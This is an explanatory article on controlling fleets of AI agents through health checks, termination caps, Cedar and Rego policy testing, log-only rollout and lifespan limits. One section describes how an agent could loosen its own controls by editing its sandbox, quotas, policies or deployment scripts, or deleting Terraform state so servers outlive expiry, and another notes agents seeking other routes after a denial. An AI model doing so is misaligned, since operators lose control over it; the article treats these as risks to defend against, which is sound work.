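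A person can make distinctions that the software can't, such as whether an agent is stuck or doing something tedious, but people's time is limited. At ten minutes each, investigating the 86 daily false alarms in the earlier example would take about 14 hours of work a day. It makes sense to send a person only the cases that remain after a message and a pause, and to give the pause a deadline so that an unanswered alert doesn't hold a machine indefinitely.

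Termination is the right response when the process is dead or won't respond, when the milder steps have failed, or when the agent has reached a hard limit on time or money. The Hitchhiker's Guide recommends that when an agent can't complete its task, it should report what it achieved, why it stopped and what would help, and save its state so somebody can resume the work. A hung agent can't do any of this, even in the 30 seconds Kubernetes allows for shutdown. Its work survives only if it had been saving regularly to a disk that outlasts the container.

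### A cap on how many agents can be stopped at once

After the October 2025 outage, AWS said it was adding a "velocity control mechanism", which limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. A similar limit would suit a fleet of agents. With 10,000 agents and 86 false alarms a day, the health system would normally stop about four agents an hour by mistake. A cap of 20 an hour leaves room for real faults. If a model outage then makes every agent fail its health check, the system stops 20 in the first hour instead of all 10,000 in the first minute. Reaching the cap should also alert a person, because many simultaneous failures usually have a shared cause.

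Liveness probes can't enforce such a cap, because the kubelet on each machine acts on its own probe results and has no count of the containers that other kubelets have killed. The liveness probe should therefore test only whether the program has hung, and a central controller that can count its own terminations should handle everything else.

The cap delays termination when the agents really are failing. If a faulty release sends all 10,000 agents into a loop, stopping them at 20 an hour would take 500 hours. The cap should therefore apply only to terminations based on a health signal. Spending limits and expiry dates should take effect regardless of the cap, and an operator who can see that the agents are doing damage needs a way to stop all of them immediately.

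## How do operators know that a policy says what they meant?

A cap on terminations, like the other limits described so far, works only if the written rule matches what its author intended. A policy engine applies a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one. Somebody complains within hours if the mistake blocks legitimate work, but a mistake that lets too much through causes no failures and can go unnoticed for months.

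### A lifespan rule that misses agents with no lifespan

Suppose a company's creation service sends each request for an agent to Open Policy Agent, which applies this rule:

```rego
package lifespan

default allow := true

allow := false if { input.lifespan_hours > 8 }
```

A Rego policy might allow agents by default and deny any request whose `lifespan_hours` is above 8. A reviewer would probably read this as "allow an agent unless it would run for more than eight hours" and approve it. But if a request leaves out `lifespan_hours`, Rego has nothing to compare with 8, so the denial rule doesn't apply and the default allows an agent that would run forever.

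Unit tests expose the fault, provided that one of them leaves the field out:

```rego
package lifespan_test

import data.lifespan

test_allows_8_hours if {
  lifespan.allow with input as {"lifespan_hours": 8}
}

test_denies_9_hours if {
  not lifespan.allow with input as {"lifespan_hours": 9}
}

test_denies_missing_lifespan if {
  not lifespan.allow with input as {"name": "invoice-reconciler"}
}
```

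The first two tests pass and the third fails. The safest fix is to describe the acceptable requests and deny everything else:

```rego
default allow := false

allow if {
  input.lifespan_hours > 0
  input.lifespan_hours <= 8
}
```

This version passes all three tests. It also denies an empty value, a number written as text, and −1, which some programs use to mean "no limit". Each of these cases should have its own test, because somebody may rewrite the rule later.

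Red Hat's *Eliminating the ‘Rego tax’* (2026) recommends automatically running policies against known-good and known-bad samples. It warns that machine-written Kubernetes rules often forget edge cases such as init containers, which run before the main container. A rule that limits processor use but has this gap would pass any test that used only ordinary containers.

### What Cedar's analysis can prove

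A unit test checks a policy against one request, which the test's author has to think of. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a tool that checks a set of Cedar policies against every possible request. It translates the policies into a mathematical formula, and a solver then either finds a request that breaks a stated property or proves that none exists. AWS has also proved that the translation is correct, so the results hold for the policies as they run in production.

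Within one set of policies, the tool finds permits that are redundant because another permit covers the same requests, conditions that can never be true, permits that a forbid policy cancels completely, and actions that the set always denies. Suppose one policy permits research agents to run for up to eight hours. Another is meant to forbid runs of more than 24 hours, but its author typed `<` instead of `>`. The second policy then forbids every run that the first permits, and the tool reports the conflict.

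The tool can also compare two versions of a policy set. The new version may be equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable, which means that each version allows something the other denies. This is useful because a change that looks stricter can widen access. The following change is adapted from an example about discounts in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*:

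```diff
 permit (principal, action == Action::"createSandbox", resource)
 when { context.lifespanHours <= 8 }
-unless { context.usesGpu };
+unless { context.usesGpu && context.lifespanHours > 2 };
```

The added condition narrows the denial, although it looks like another restriction. The old version denied every sandbox with a graphics processor, while the new one allows them for up to two hours. The comparison returns "more permissive", so the reviewer can ask whether the author intended that.

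A comparison can also catch the missing-lifespan fault. The team writes a short reference policy that permits only sandboxes with a lifespan of at most eight hours, then checks that the real policies are equivalent to it or less permissive. Any other result means that the real policies allow at least one request they shouldn't. The team still has to think of the property to check, but it doesn't have to think of every request that might violate it.

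AgentCore runs the analysis when an administrator attaches policies to a gateway, and it rejects the change if it finds an error. Policy authors can override this. The sample command in AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* does so by ignoring all findings. The analysis has no access to facts outside the policies, so it can't establish whether eight hours is the right limit, whether the calling program sends hours or minutes, or whether some agents bypass the gateway.

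The analysis is possible because Cedar is stateless and has no loops. If a policy had a temporal condition, such as a spending cap, the analysis would have to cover every possible history of earlier actions. InfoQ reports that AWS built Dogwood as a separate language, rather than extending Cedar, because supporting temporal conditions means giving up this analysis.

A team can keep part of the benefit by analysing its ordinary policies separately. If its temporal policies only forbid requests, adding them can't allow anything that the ordinary policies deny. A proof that no agent gets more than eight hours therefore still holds, though a temporal policy that permits requests could break it. The temporal policies need tests that replay sequences of calls, including overlapping calls like the three transfers that got past a $5,000 cap.

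### Generating policies from an agent's instructions

Many companies already have their rules in ordinary prose, and translating them by hand is slow. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a pipeline that automates the translation. A language model, the generator, reads the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and the company's policy documents, and writes Cedar policies. A "hard critic" uses Cedar's tools to check for syntax errors, references to things that don't exist, contradictions and rules with no effect. A "soft critic" uses two further model calls to judge whether the policies match the original text. The generator revises the policies in response to both critics.

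They tested the pipeline on MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents work with simulated medical records. Earlier researchers had written an 88-rule policy for it and coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues generated Cedar policies from the same 88 rules, had another model copy extra restrictions from the earlier researchers' code, and replayed recorded runs through the result. Cedar can block tool calls but not conversation, so the clearest figures come from runs in which the agent tried to change a record:

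| Agent's tools | Ordinary tasks: runs blocked | Adversarial tasks: runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web requests | 89 of 89 | 34 of 34 |
| A separate tool for each operation | 79 of 84 | 33 of 33 |
| The same tools with hand-coded guardrails | 85 of 86 | 32 of 32 |

The generated policies cover more of the written rules than the hand-coded version, and they blocked every adversarial run that attempted a change. They also blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary runs that attempted one (about 98%). A single rule forbidding all changes would have scored 100% in every row.

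Two rules that require the user's confirmation before a change each fired 416 times, more than any other rule. The written policy requires this confirmation, so the translation may be faithful. But the experiment measured coverage, so it doesn't show whether a hospital could get any work done under these policies.

Some of the published rules also combine badly. One forbids marking an order "stat" (urgent) unless the user asked for urgency. Another, copied from the earlier code, forbids any priority except "stat". Together, they allow a routine order only if the agent leaves the priority out. Cedar's standard checks wouldn't flag this, because some orders still pass.

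The missing-field problem appears here too. One rule forbids a wrong date on an observation, such as a laboratory result, and another forbids leaving the date out, with a comment that "Both are needed". Another rule requires an observation's status to be "final", but no rule forbids leaving the status out, so an observation with no status passes.

### What plain-language tools leave to a person

AWS offers its customers a similar service. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* covers the version that produces Cedar, and warns against conditions such as "when the amount is reasonable". *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a newer version that accepts whole documents. This version splits a document into single rules, sets aside those that Dogwood can't express, translates the rest and checks the translations with the Dogwood compiler.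 The customer gets each policy next to the sentence it came from, and a list of the rules set aside.

The compiler checks only that a policy is well formed and that every name in it exists. Mondl and colleagues use a second model to judge the meaning, while AWS leaves that to the person who owns the document. That person has the most to check when the original sentence is vague. For example, AWS points out that "no more than three transfers per hour" could apply to each caller or to each account. Similarly, "at most 20 new agents a day" could count requests or successful creations, per person or per team, since midnight or over the past 24 hours.

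The list of rules set aside needs just as much attention. "Shut down any agent after eight hours" would presumably be on it, because the rule requires starting an action and a policy engine can only allow or deny one. Unless someone builds a timer for it, nothing will enforce the rule.

Red Hat's experimental policy generator gives the model less freedom. People write and test the templates, and the model chooses one and fills in where it applies. This avoids most logic errors, but the scope can still be wrong because the tool can limit a rule to the namespaces where it found violations. If every research sandbox had an expiry on the day of the scan, the expiry rule might not cover the research team, and it would then miss the first sandbox the team created without an expiry.

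### From log-only mode to enforcement

AgentCore's log-only mode evaluates policies without enforcing them, using real requests that include cases nobody thought to test. It can apply to a whole policy engine, or to a single policy while the others stay in force. New policies are enforced by default, so the author has to choose log-only mode. AgentCore then counts the requests where the policy would have changed the decision. AWS treats a count that stays at zero as the main sign that the policy is ready, because it means enforcement won't block current traffic.

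But a rule that tests the wrong field also has a count of zero, because it never matches anything. The team should send a request that the rule ought to deny and check that the count rises. Log-only mode lets this request through, so the request needs a harmless target. AgentCore also evaluates each log-only policy separately, so the counts don't show how several new policies would behave together.

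If the count isn't zero, somebody has to compare the decisions with what operators wanted. A reviewer could read 50 requests the policy would have denied and 50 it would have allowed. The allowed requests matter because the count never includes dangerous requests that the rule missed.

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) compared policy decisions with human judgments on 150 invented cases. Two people independently judged the cases as allow, review or deny, without seeing the software's answers. The study's Open Policy Agent and Cedar policies never allowed a case that the judges would have stopped, but of the 80 cases that the judges would have allowed, the policies sent 30 to a person for review.

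The researchers' own provisional labels had also differed from the judges' answers on 30 cases. In each, the researchers had called for a review that the judges considered unnecessary. The engines therefore seem to have done what the policies' authors expected, and those authors were more cautious than the judges. Unit tests written by the same authors would have passed. The two judges agreed on all 150 cases, which suggests that the cases were clearer than real requests often are.

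Red Hat recommends one to two weeks in log-only mode for every policy. That is long enough for rules that apply to hundreds of requests a day, but it can easily miss an agent that runs once a quarter. A team with such agents can also run the policy over the agents' stored declarations.

The next step is to enforce the policy for a few agents. A Kubernetes policy can deny requests in one namespace and only record them in others, so a platform team with 1,000 agents might start with ten of its own. The team can then see how agents react to a denial, which log-only mode can't show. An agent might report the problem, retry the call hundreds of times or look for another way to get the same result.

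Temporal policies are harder to introduce gradually, because AWS ends an engine's active policy sessions whenever somebody adds or updates a temporal policy. Adding one in log-only mode and later updating it to enforce its rules therefore apparently interrupts agents and resets their running totals at least twice.

### When the policy engine can't be reached

If the engine crashes or the network fails, the enforcement point must either let each request through without applying the rules (failing open) or refuse it (failing closed). Mondl and colleagues chose to fail closed on any error, which puts safety ahead of availability. I think the right choice depends on what the rule controls.

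Creation rules should fail closed, because a new agent can usually wait an hour, but one admitted without an expiry can keep running long after the engine recovers. The engine's own pods need an exemption, or a crashed engine could block its own restart. The rules should check Sandbox objects rather than every pod, so that existing agents can still get replacement pods during an engine outage.

Rate limits can fail open, as AgentCore's do by default, but spending limits need more care. If they failed closed, even a two-minute outage would halt every agent in the middle of its work. A small offline allowance is a good compromise. If the enforcement point keeps its own count and lets each of 200 agents spend up to $2 without a policy decision, an outage costs at most $400, however long it lasts.

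Termination is different because refusing a request to stop an agent leaves it running. If a rule checks every deletion to prevent accidental removal of production agents, and that rule fails closed, then while the engine is down operators can't delete an agent that is doing damage. Requests to stop an agent should therefore go through even then, and a stricter check can protect its disks. Deadlines should work without the engine, as `shutdownTime` in Agent Sandbox does.

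Teams should turn the policy engine off in a test environment to check whether requests stop or go through unchecked, because documentation doesn't always make this clear. For example, AWS warns that temporal enforcement "fails" if the gateway lacks a particular permission, which could mean either outcome.

### Keeping agents away from their own limits

Even a correct rule gives little protection if the agent can change it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) offers formal guarantees for software that checks agents' actions, but excludes policies that let an action modify the policy or the state of the enforcing process. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues assume that ordinary platform security protects the policy repository, and recommend that a second person approve policy changes even where the rest of the process is automatic.

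The invoice agent's account therefore shouldn't be able to edit its own Sandbox object, its namespace's quota or the cluster's policies. It also shouldn't have access to the policy repository or to Terraform's state file, which records the infrastructure that Terraform manages. If an agent deleted a server's entry from that file, Terraform would lose track of the server, and the automatic destruction at expiry would leave it running.

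On AgentCore, anyone with permission to update a gateway can switch its policy engine to log-only mode, after which no policy can deny anything.

Agents can also change their own limits indirectly. A coding agent that can't edit a policy may be able to edit the script that uses an administrator's credentials to deploy policies. That script needs the same protection as the policies.

Tools that write policies need limited permissions too. Red Hat's generator connects to the cluster with the engineer's existing credentials. If the engineer is an administrator, the generator may also be able to apply or delete the policies it drafts. It only needs to read the cluster, so a read-only account is safer. Red Hat also recommends that a security engineer review every generated policy before the usual pipeline deploys it.

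### When the running settings drift from the files

Drift is a difference between the settings in the reviewed files and those in the running system. It often begins with a reasonable decision. For example, an operator might switch a policy to log-only mode because it is blocking useful agents, then forget to switch it back, leaving the policy marked as enforced in the file when it is only logging violations.

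A scheduled script can find this by comparing the two, but it has to read each policy's `enforcementMode` field, because in AWS's sample output a policy in log-only mode still has a `status` of `ACTIVE`. The script also has to check the engine's mode on every gateway, because a policy whose `enforcementMode` is `ACTIVE` blocks nothing if the engine is in log-only mode.

Some teams let software automatically reset changed settings to the values in the files. This corrects forgotten changes, but it can also undo an emergency measure, such as a rate limit of zero on an agent that is doing damage. Operators need a way to exempt such a change for a fixed time.

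Operators can check a policy most directly by regularly sending a request that it should refuse. In Kubernetes, a server-side dry run passes a request through admission control without creating anything. An hourly job could use a dry run to request a sandbox with no expiry, and alert the team if the cluster accepts. This check would catch a policy in the wrong mode, an engine that has failed open, or a rule rewritten to check the expiry only when the field is present.

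## How much do strict lifecycle rules slow experiments?

A lifecycle rule can pass every test and still do more harm than good. Strict rules hinder experiments most, because someone trying out a new agent doesn't know whether it will need ten minutes or two days. The invoice agent, by contrast, does the same work every night, so its operators can measure how long it takes and set a limit slightly above that.

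### What a rule costs and what it saves

Strict lifecycle rules slow experiments most visibly by making researchers wait for approval. Suppose a researcher tries three versions of an agent a day, and each result determines what she tries next. If every version needs an approval that arrives the next morning, she gets through five versions a week instead of 15. Approving the whole project once, with a budget and a list of permissions, would give the reviewer much the same information and delay the researcher by only a day.

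Limits also end runs that were going well. The company then pays twice for the same work, and the researcher gets her answer later. Mistaken health checks and tight token budgets can add to these losses. Exceptions also take time. If five runs in a hundred need one, and each exception takes 20 minutes of a researcher's time and 10 of a reviewer's, exceptions take two and a half hours of staff time per hundred runs.

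The least visible effect of strict lifecycle rules is that some people bypass them. A researcher whose runs keep ending early can use a personal API key to run her agent from her laptop, where it has no expiry, quota or sponsor. The company's figures may even improve, because they no longer include its longest runs.

Strict lifecycle rules can also save money, and the easiest saving to measure is on idle compute. In November 2026 AWS added a pricing option for AgentCore in which the customer commits to a baseline of processor and memory. According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the customer pays for that baseline until the session ends, so a forgotten session costs money even when idle.

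Revoking forgotten access helps only in the rare month when an attacker finds an old credential, and it requires the agent's identity to have an end date.

Time limits are a clumsy way to prevent runaway spending. A dollar limit stops an expensive loop sooner and doesn't interrupt a cheap run that takes all day.

### A four-hour cap on 100 runs

In this example with invented figures, a team starts 100 experimental runs, each costing $10 an hour for the machine and the model. Ninety-two finish within four hours, and five good ones need longer. The other three are abandoned, and each would continue for 60 hours before anybody noticed.

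A four-hour cap cuts 56 hours from each abandoned run, which saves 3 × 56 × $10 = $1,680. It also ends the five good runs, which the team then has to restart with a longer limit, wasting 5 × 4 × $10 = $200. The net saving is $1,480, or $296 for each good run ended, so the cap is worthwhile only if the delay to each of those runs costs less than about $296.

If an hour of the researcher's time costs $100, the break-even is about three hours, or $300. A run that she restarts in the background while doing something else probably costs less than that, but one that ends overnight, just before she has to present the result, could cost far more.

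In general, if a run costs *p* dollars an hour, *a* abandoned runs would last *H* hours, and *g* good runs need longer than the cap of *L* hours, the break-even delay cost for each good run is:

D = p × (a(H − L)/g − L)

Small changes to the example move the answer a long way:

| Change to the example | Saved | Wasted | Break-even delay cost per good run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,680 | $200 | $296 |
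| One abandoned run instead of three | $560 | $200 | $72 |
| Abandoned runs would have ended after 8 hours anyway | $120 | $200 | The cap loses money even if delay is free |
| An 8-hour cap, which all five good runs fit within | $1,560 | $0 | No good runs end early |

The third row describes a team that adds a four-hour cap on a platform such as AgentCore, where machines already end after eight hours by default. In the fourth row, doubling the cap reduces the saving by only $120 and lets all five good runs finish. Because abandoned runs can last so much longer than good ones, most of the saving comes from having any limit, and tightening it adds little. An idle timeout further weakens the case for a tight cap because it ends abandoned runs that are doing nothing.

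AWS suggests its shortest limits for the people most likely to be experimenting. To make cleanup quick and cheap, its documentation proposes a maximum of 30 minutes for development and 15 minutes for demonstrations and tests, compared with eight hours for batch processing. Thirty minutes is plenty for checking that an agent starts and answers, but it is a poor default for an experiment of unknown length.

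The example leaves out unapproved tools, which could reverse the result. If the cap leads one researcher to run an agent on a personal account and she forgets about it for a week, that run costs $1,680 at $10 an hour, as much as the cap saved on all 100 runs.

### How saved work changes the sum

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a program's work from which it can resume. Frequent checkpoints waste time on saving, and infrequent ones lose more work when the program stops. In 1974 John Young published a simple formula for the best interval between them:

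T = √(2δM)

Here δ is the time one save takes and M is the average time between interruptions. Saving at intervals of T uses a share δ/T of the running time. Each interruption loses half an interval of work on average, a share of T/2M. The formula gives the interval that minimizes the sum of these two losses.

If a save takes one minute and something interrupts the agent every eight hours on average, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 480), or about 31 minutes. Saving and redoing lost work then take about 6.5% of the running time. The exact interval matters little, because saving every 15 minutes or every hour raises the loss only to about 8%.

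Suppose the agents in the example save every 31 minutes. A good run that hits the cap then loses about 16 minutes of work, so the five together waste $13 instead of $200. If the 92 short runs average one hour and the five long ones need six hours each, all 100 runs take 134 hours under the cap, and saving adds about $43 to their cost. The break-even therefore rises slightly, from $296 to about $325.

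The delay shrinks much more. The researcher resumes from the last save instead of repeating four hours of work, so a kill that would have delayed her by half a day might now delay her by half an hour. For most teams the time saved matters more than the compute, and it makes a fairly tight cap tolerable.

Young's formula assumes that interruptions come without warning, as crashes and mistaken kills do. But an agent can look up its deadline and save just before it, losing almost no work to the cap. It still needs regular saves in case it crashes first.

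Agents also have more to save than a numerical simulation. The conversation and files are easy to copy, but an agent may have acted on the outside world since its last checkpoint. If it saves at 14:00, emails a supplier at 14:10 and stops at 14:20, the resumed agent may send the email again. It should also save after every action that it can't safely repeat. Even then, it could stop between sending the email and saving, so it is safer to use a payment or message service that recognises duplicates.

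### What approvals did for software teams

The best-known evidence on the drawbacks of approvals comes from DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on software delivery. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* surveyed people who work in or closely with technology teams and grouped them by how often their teams released changes, how long a change took, how often changes failed and how quickly the team recovered.

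In DORA's survey, respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group if their organisation required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes. DORA found no evidence that this approval was associated with fewer failed changes. The data instead supported the hypothesis that extra approvals slow releases, so teams release larger batches less often, and larger batches fail more. Respondents who understood the approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group.

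This evidence is weaker than it looks. DORA surveyed people at one point in time, so it can't rule out that companies created approval boards because their software kept failing. Respondents also passed the survey on to people they knew, and DORA acknowledges that the sample probably leaves out organisations unfamiliar with its methods. The link between approvals and performance was significant at the 5% level, while most links in the study were significant at the stricter 0.1% level. Company size was also related to performance, and large companies are presumably more likely to have boards.

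DORA's earlier work reached a similar conclusion. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the 2018 book *Accelerate*, in which three DORA researchers called outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". Because this comes from the same research programme, it isn't independent confirmation.

A British regulator's figures are more independent. According to High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023), the Financial Conduct Authority studied about a million production changes and found that approval boards accepted more than 90% of major ones. Some firms rejected no changes during 2019. A board that rejects nothing could still be useful if it makes people prepare more carefully, but its approvals alone don't show that it catches mistakes.

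Later DORA work has turned to AI, but DORA's guidance for practitioners, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 result. The 2025 report drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*). It found that AI helps teams deliver more software but often reduces stability (Harvey, 2025, *DORA 2025*). Lower stability is a reason to add checks, though not necessarily human ones. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that reviews are already under pressure.

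The 2025 report also supports the earlier finding about clarity. Sev (2026) writes in a summary of the report, *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*, that developers work with less friction when they know exactly which AI tools they may use. Sev concludes that a company needs an explicit policy, but not necessarily a restrictive one.

DORA's proposed replacement for outside approval fits agents well. A colleague on the same team reviews each change, and an automated check blocks any change that would raise computing or storage costs above a threshold, even if the colleague approved it. A policy engine can run this check.

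DORA found no evidence that approval boards reduce failures, but this finding applies less well to reviews of access. DORA counted visible failures, which excessive permissions seldom cause, so a reviewer may still be useful for catching excessive access.

### What shared clusters show about guessing run times

For decades, shared research clusters have limited how long jobs can run. A scientist who submits a job states how long it needs, and the scheduler normally kills it if it runs over. Scientists respond by asking for more time than they expect to use. In 2004 Cynthia Bailey Lee and colleagues tested whether users of a supercomputer in San Diego could estimate more accurately with no threat of their jobs being killed and a reward for accuracy. About half gave better estimates, but average accuracy didn't improve substantially.

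If scientists can't predict how long their own programs will run, people who launch agents will probably do no better, because an agent chooses its own steps. People who have to enter an expected run time on a form are likely to pad their guesses, so a default based on the measured length of earlier runs should work better.

DORA and the San Diego study are evidence about how people respond to approvals and time limits. Neither measured agents, and the size of the effect could be quite different for them.

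### From eight hours to 14 days

On 7 August 2026 AWS released AgentCore's Instances option, which raised the maximum machine lifetime from eight hours to 14 days. InfoQ's *Multi Agent Collaboration Gets Persistent Compute in Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) says the option is for teams whose agents no longer fit the eight-hour limit. Tarre's *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents* (2026) lists software development, security reviews and the automated use of graphical programs as work that may continue for hours or days. In November AWS extended the option to six more commercial regions and one US government region.

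AWS presumably expected customers to want longer runs when it built and expanded the option. But the launch also added graphics processors and let several agents share files on one machine, so some customers may want it for other reasons. In *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime's Instances feature has been released!*, Kamino (2026) recalls first wondering when anyone would use it. The launch is a sign of demand, but it isn't evidence of how many long runs produce anything useful.

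The higher ceiling makes the choice of limit more important. At $10 an hour, a busy agent that everyone has forgotten costs $80 over eight hours and $3,360 over 14 days.

Better models are another reason to expect longer runs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation group METR, November 2026).

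METR often expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person takes. This is different from how long an agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At three times human speed, an agent would finish a 24-hour task in eight hours, exactly AgentCore's older ceiling. At five times, it would take just under five hours, which is within that ceiling but would exceed a four-hour cap.

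The speed advantage applies to successful runs, and half the attempts at tasks at the time horizon fail. A failing agent may continue until something stops it, so agents still need a limit even as models improve. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for tests or a long calculation may also be no faster than a person.

The trend in time horizons is a better guide than any single figure. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,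 found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so equal multiples don't always represent equal progress.

In January 2026, METR estimated that time horizons double every six to seven months over the long run, or grow three- to fourfold in a year. Running times may grow more slowly, because models and machines are also getting faster. Even so, a lifespan limit that a company reviews once a year could be badly out of date by the next review. The limit should also vary with the kind of work. METR reported that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

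### Tight defaults or loose limits in a closed environment

Supporters of tight defaults everywhere can point out that a default is the only rule that applies to an abandoned run, because its owner has stopped thinking about it and won't set a shorter limit. The inconvenience falls on people with useful runs, who are paying attention and can ask for more time. Uniform limits are also easier to test, and they don't require anyone to judge which experiments are harmless. The DN42 agent, for example, was a hobby project with full access to an AWS account.

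The argument for loose limits is that lifespan rules are mostly meant to prevent wasted money and misused access, and a company can limit both directly. It can give experimenters a separate cloud account with no production data, no route to internal systems and a spending cap of, say, $2,000 a month. The worst outcome is then a loss of roughly $2,000, whether an agent runs for an hour or a fortnight. A four-hour limit in that account would mainly interrupt people, and the longest experiments may be the ones attempting something nobody has managed before.

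This argument holds only if the boundary does, and an experimenter may break it by adding a real customer file "just to test" or copying in a credential that works elsewhere. The spending cap has to block requests before the money is gone, so it can't rely on billing data, which can arrive a day late. Forgotten agents can also use up a cap that the whole team shares. Three abandoned runs of 60 hours at $10 an hour would use $1,800 of the $2,000 and leave everyone else with $200 for the rest of the month.

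Most companies seem better off with loose limits in a closed environment, provided that software enforces the boundary and each run has its own budget and idle timeout. A company that can't yet separate experiments from its real data should use tight defaults and make them easy to extend.

### Making strict rules easier to live with

DORA's guidance warns against putting all changes through the same approval process, because reviewers then can't concentrate on the risky ones. Lifespans can follow the same principle. A company might begin with tiers like these:

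| Tier | What the agent can reach | Default lifespan | Longest lifespan | Who can extend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Public data and its own files, under a spending cap | 24 hours | 14 days | The user |
| Internal | Company data, read only | 4 hours | 8 hours | The user, with a reason |
| Production | Customer data or live systems | 1 hour | 8 hours | The sponsor |

The agent's actual permissions should determine its tier, because people in a hurry will label everything "isolated". In Kubernetes, the platform team can label the namespaces that it has closed off and reserve the right to edit that label. The Kyverno rule that capped every sandbox at eight hours then needs one more variable:

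```yaml
    - name: limit
      expression: >-
        namespaceObject.metadata.?labels[?'agent-tier'].orValue('') == 'isolated'
        ? duration('336h')
        : duration('8h')
```

The last line of the rule compares the lifespan with `variables.limit` instead of eight hours. A namespace without the label gets the shorter limit, so forgetting the label is inconvenient but safe.

Self-service extension removes most of the waiting. The researcher clicks a button or runs a command, a small program moves `shutdownTime`, and the policy engine refuses anything past the tier's maximum. The agent shouldn't be able to trigger an extension. One sensible rule is to let each extension last as long as the run has lasted so far. A run with a 24-hour default can then reach 14 days with four extensions. If its owner loses interest after extending it, the run wastes no more time than it had already used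 at that point.

The agent needs a few minutes' warning to save its work, and the person running it needs several hours' warning to decide whether to extend the run. Even then, a message sent at 3 a.m. may reach nobody. Pausing the sandbox at the deadline and deleting it a week later is less disruptive than deleting it immediately. According to Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, the project's controller can pause and resume a sandbox, and persistent storage survives restarts. The project also aims to resume a sandbox automatically when somebody connects to it. A paused agent's disk still costs money, and programs that were running may have to start again.

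Ending an agent early is less annoying when a new one can start quickly. A warm pool can supply a new environment almost at once, and AWS's newer version of AgentCore Runtime starts agents from a snapshot. In November AWS added a hook that loads files and large packages in advance, so that sessions start faster. If each waiting machine in a warm pool costs $1 an hour, though, a pool of five costs $120 a day, or $12 per start for a team that starts ten agents a day.

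Some runs will still need an exception, and exceptions should expire. Otherwise permanent ones accumulate until the rule applies to few people. On Kubernetes, the platform team can put Kyverno's time-to-live label on the exception object, so that Kyverno deletes it after, say, two weeks. Deleting the exception doesn't shorten the life of a sandbox that already has a distant shutdown time, so the exception also needs a cap on the lifespan it allows.

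### What an operator should measure

The break-even sum needs real numbers, and most of them are easy to collect once somebody decides to:

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Useful runs killed | Runs that ended at a limit and that somebody restarted within two days | It misses runs that people gave up on |
| Approval time | Hours from request to decision, separately for each tier | An average hides the few requests that took a week |
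| Exception rate | Requests per 100 runs, and the share granted | It falls when people stop asking |
| Orphaned resources | Monthly cost of machines, disks and accounts whose agent or sponsor is gone | It misses anything outside the company's own accounts |

The share of useful runs killed is the most important figure and the hardest to measure. If every run stops at four hours, nobody learns whether the good ones needed five hours or 50. Log-only mode avoids this for a new rule, because the runs continue and the team can see how they end. For an existing rule, the team could exempt a random 5% of runs in the isolated tier and compare the results. It would then see how many exempted agents finish useful work after the limit and how many just keep running.

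Small samples give very uncertain estimates. If five of 100 runs were useful but killed by the cap, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. The break-even in the example would be $800 with two such runs and $113 with 11. A team should gather several hundred runs before debating a four-hour cap versus a six-hour one.

Approval time and the exception rate are more informative together. If reviewers grant 95% of exceptions after an average wait of two days, the rule mostly causes delay, and the team should raise the limit or let users extend it themselves. If reviewers refuse half, the rule is probably preventing some unjustified use. DORA also recommends asking people how confident they are of getting a change approved in time, which may reveal researchers who have stopped requesting exceptions.

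The team needs figures from before the rule took effect. DORA's May 2026 report on the returns from AI describes a dip in productivity during the first one to three months of adoption, according to DevOps Paradox's *DOP 365* (2026). A company that introduces agents and strict limits in the same month could blame the limits for that dip. Applying the rule to half the teams first and comparing them with the others would separate the effect of the limits from the effect of adoption.
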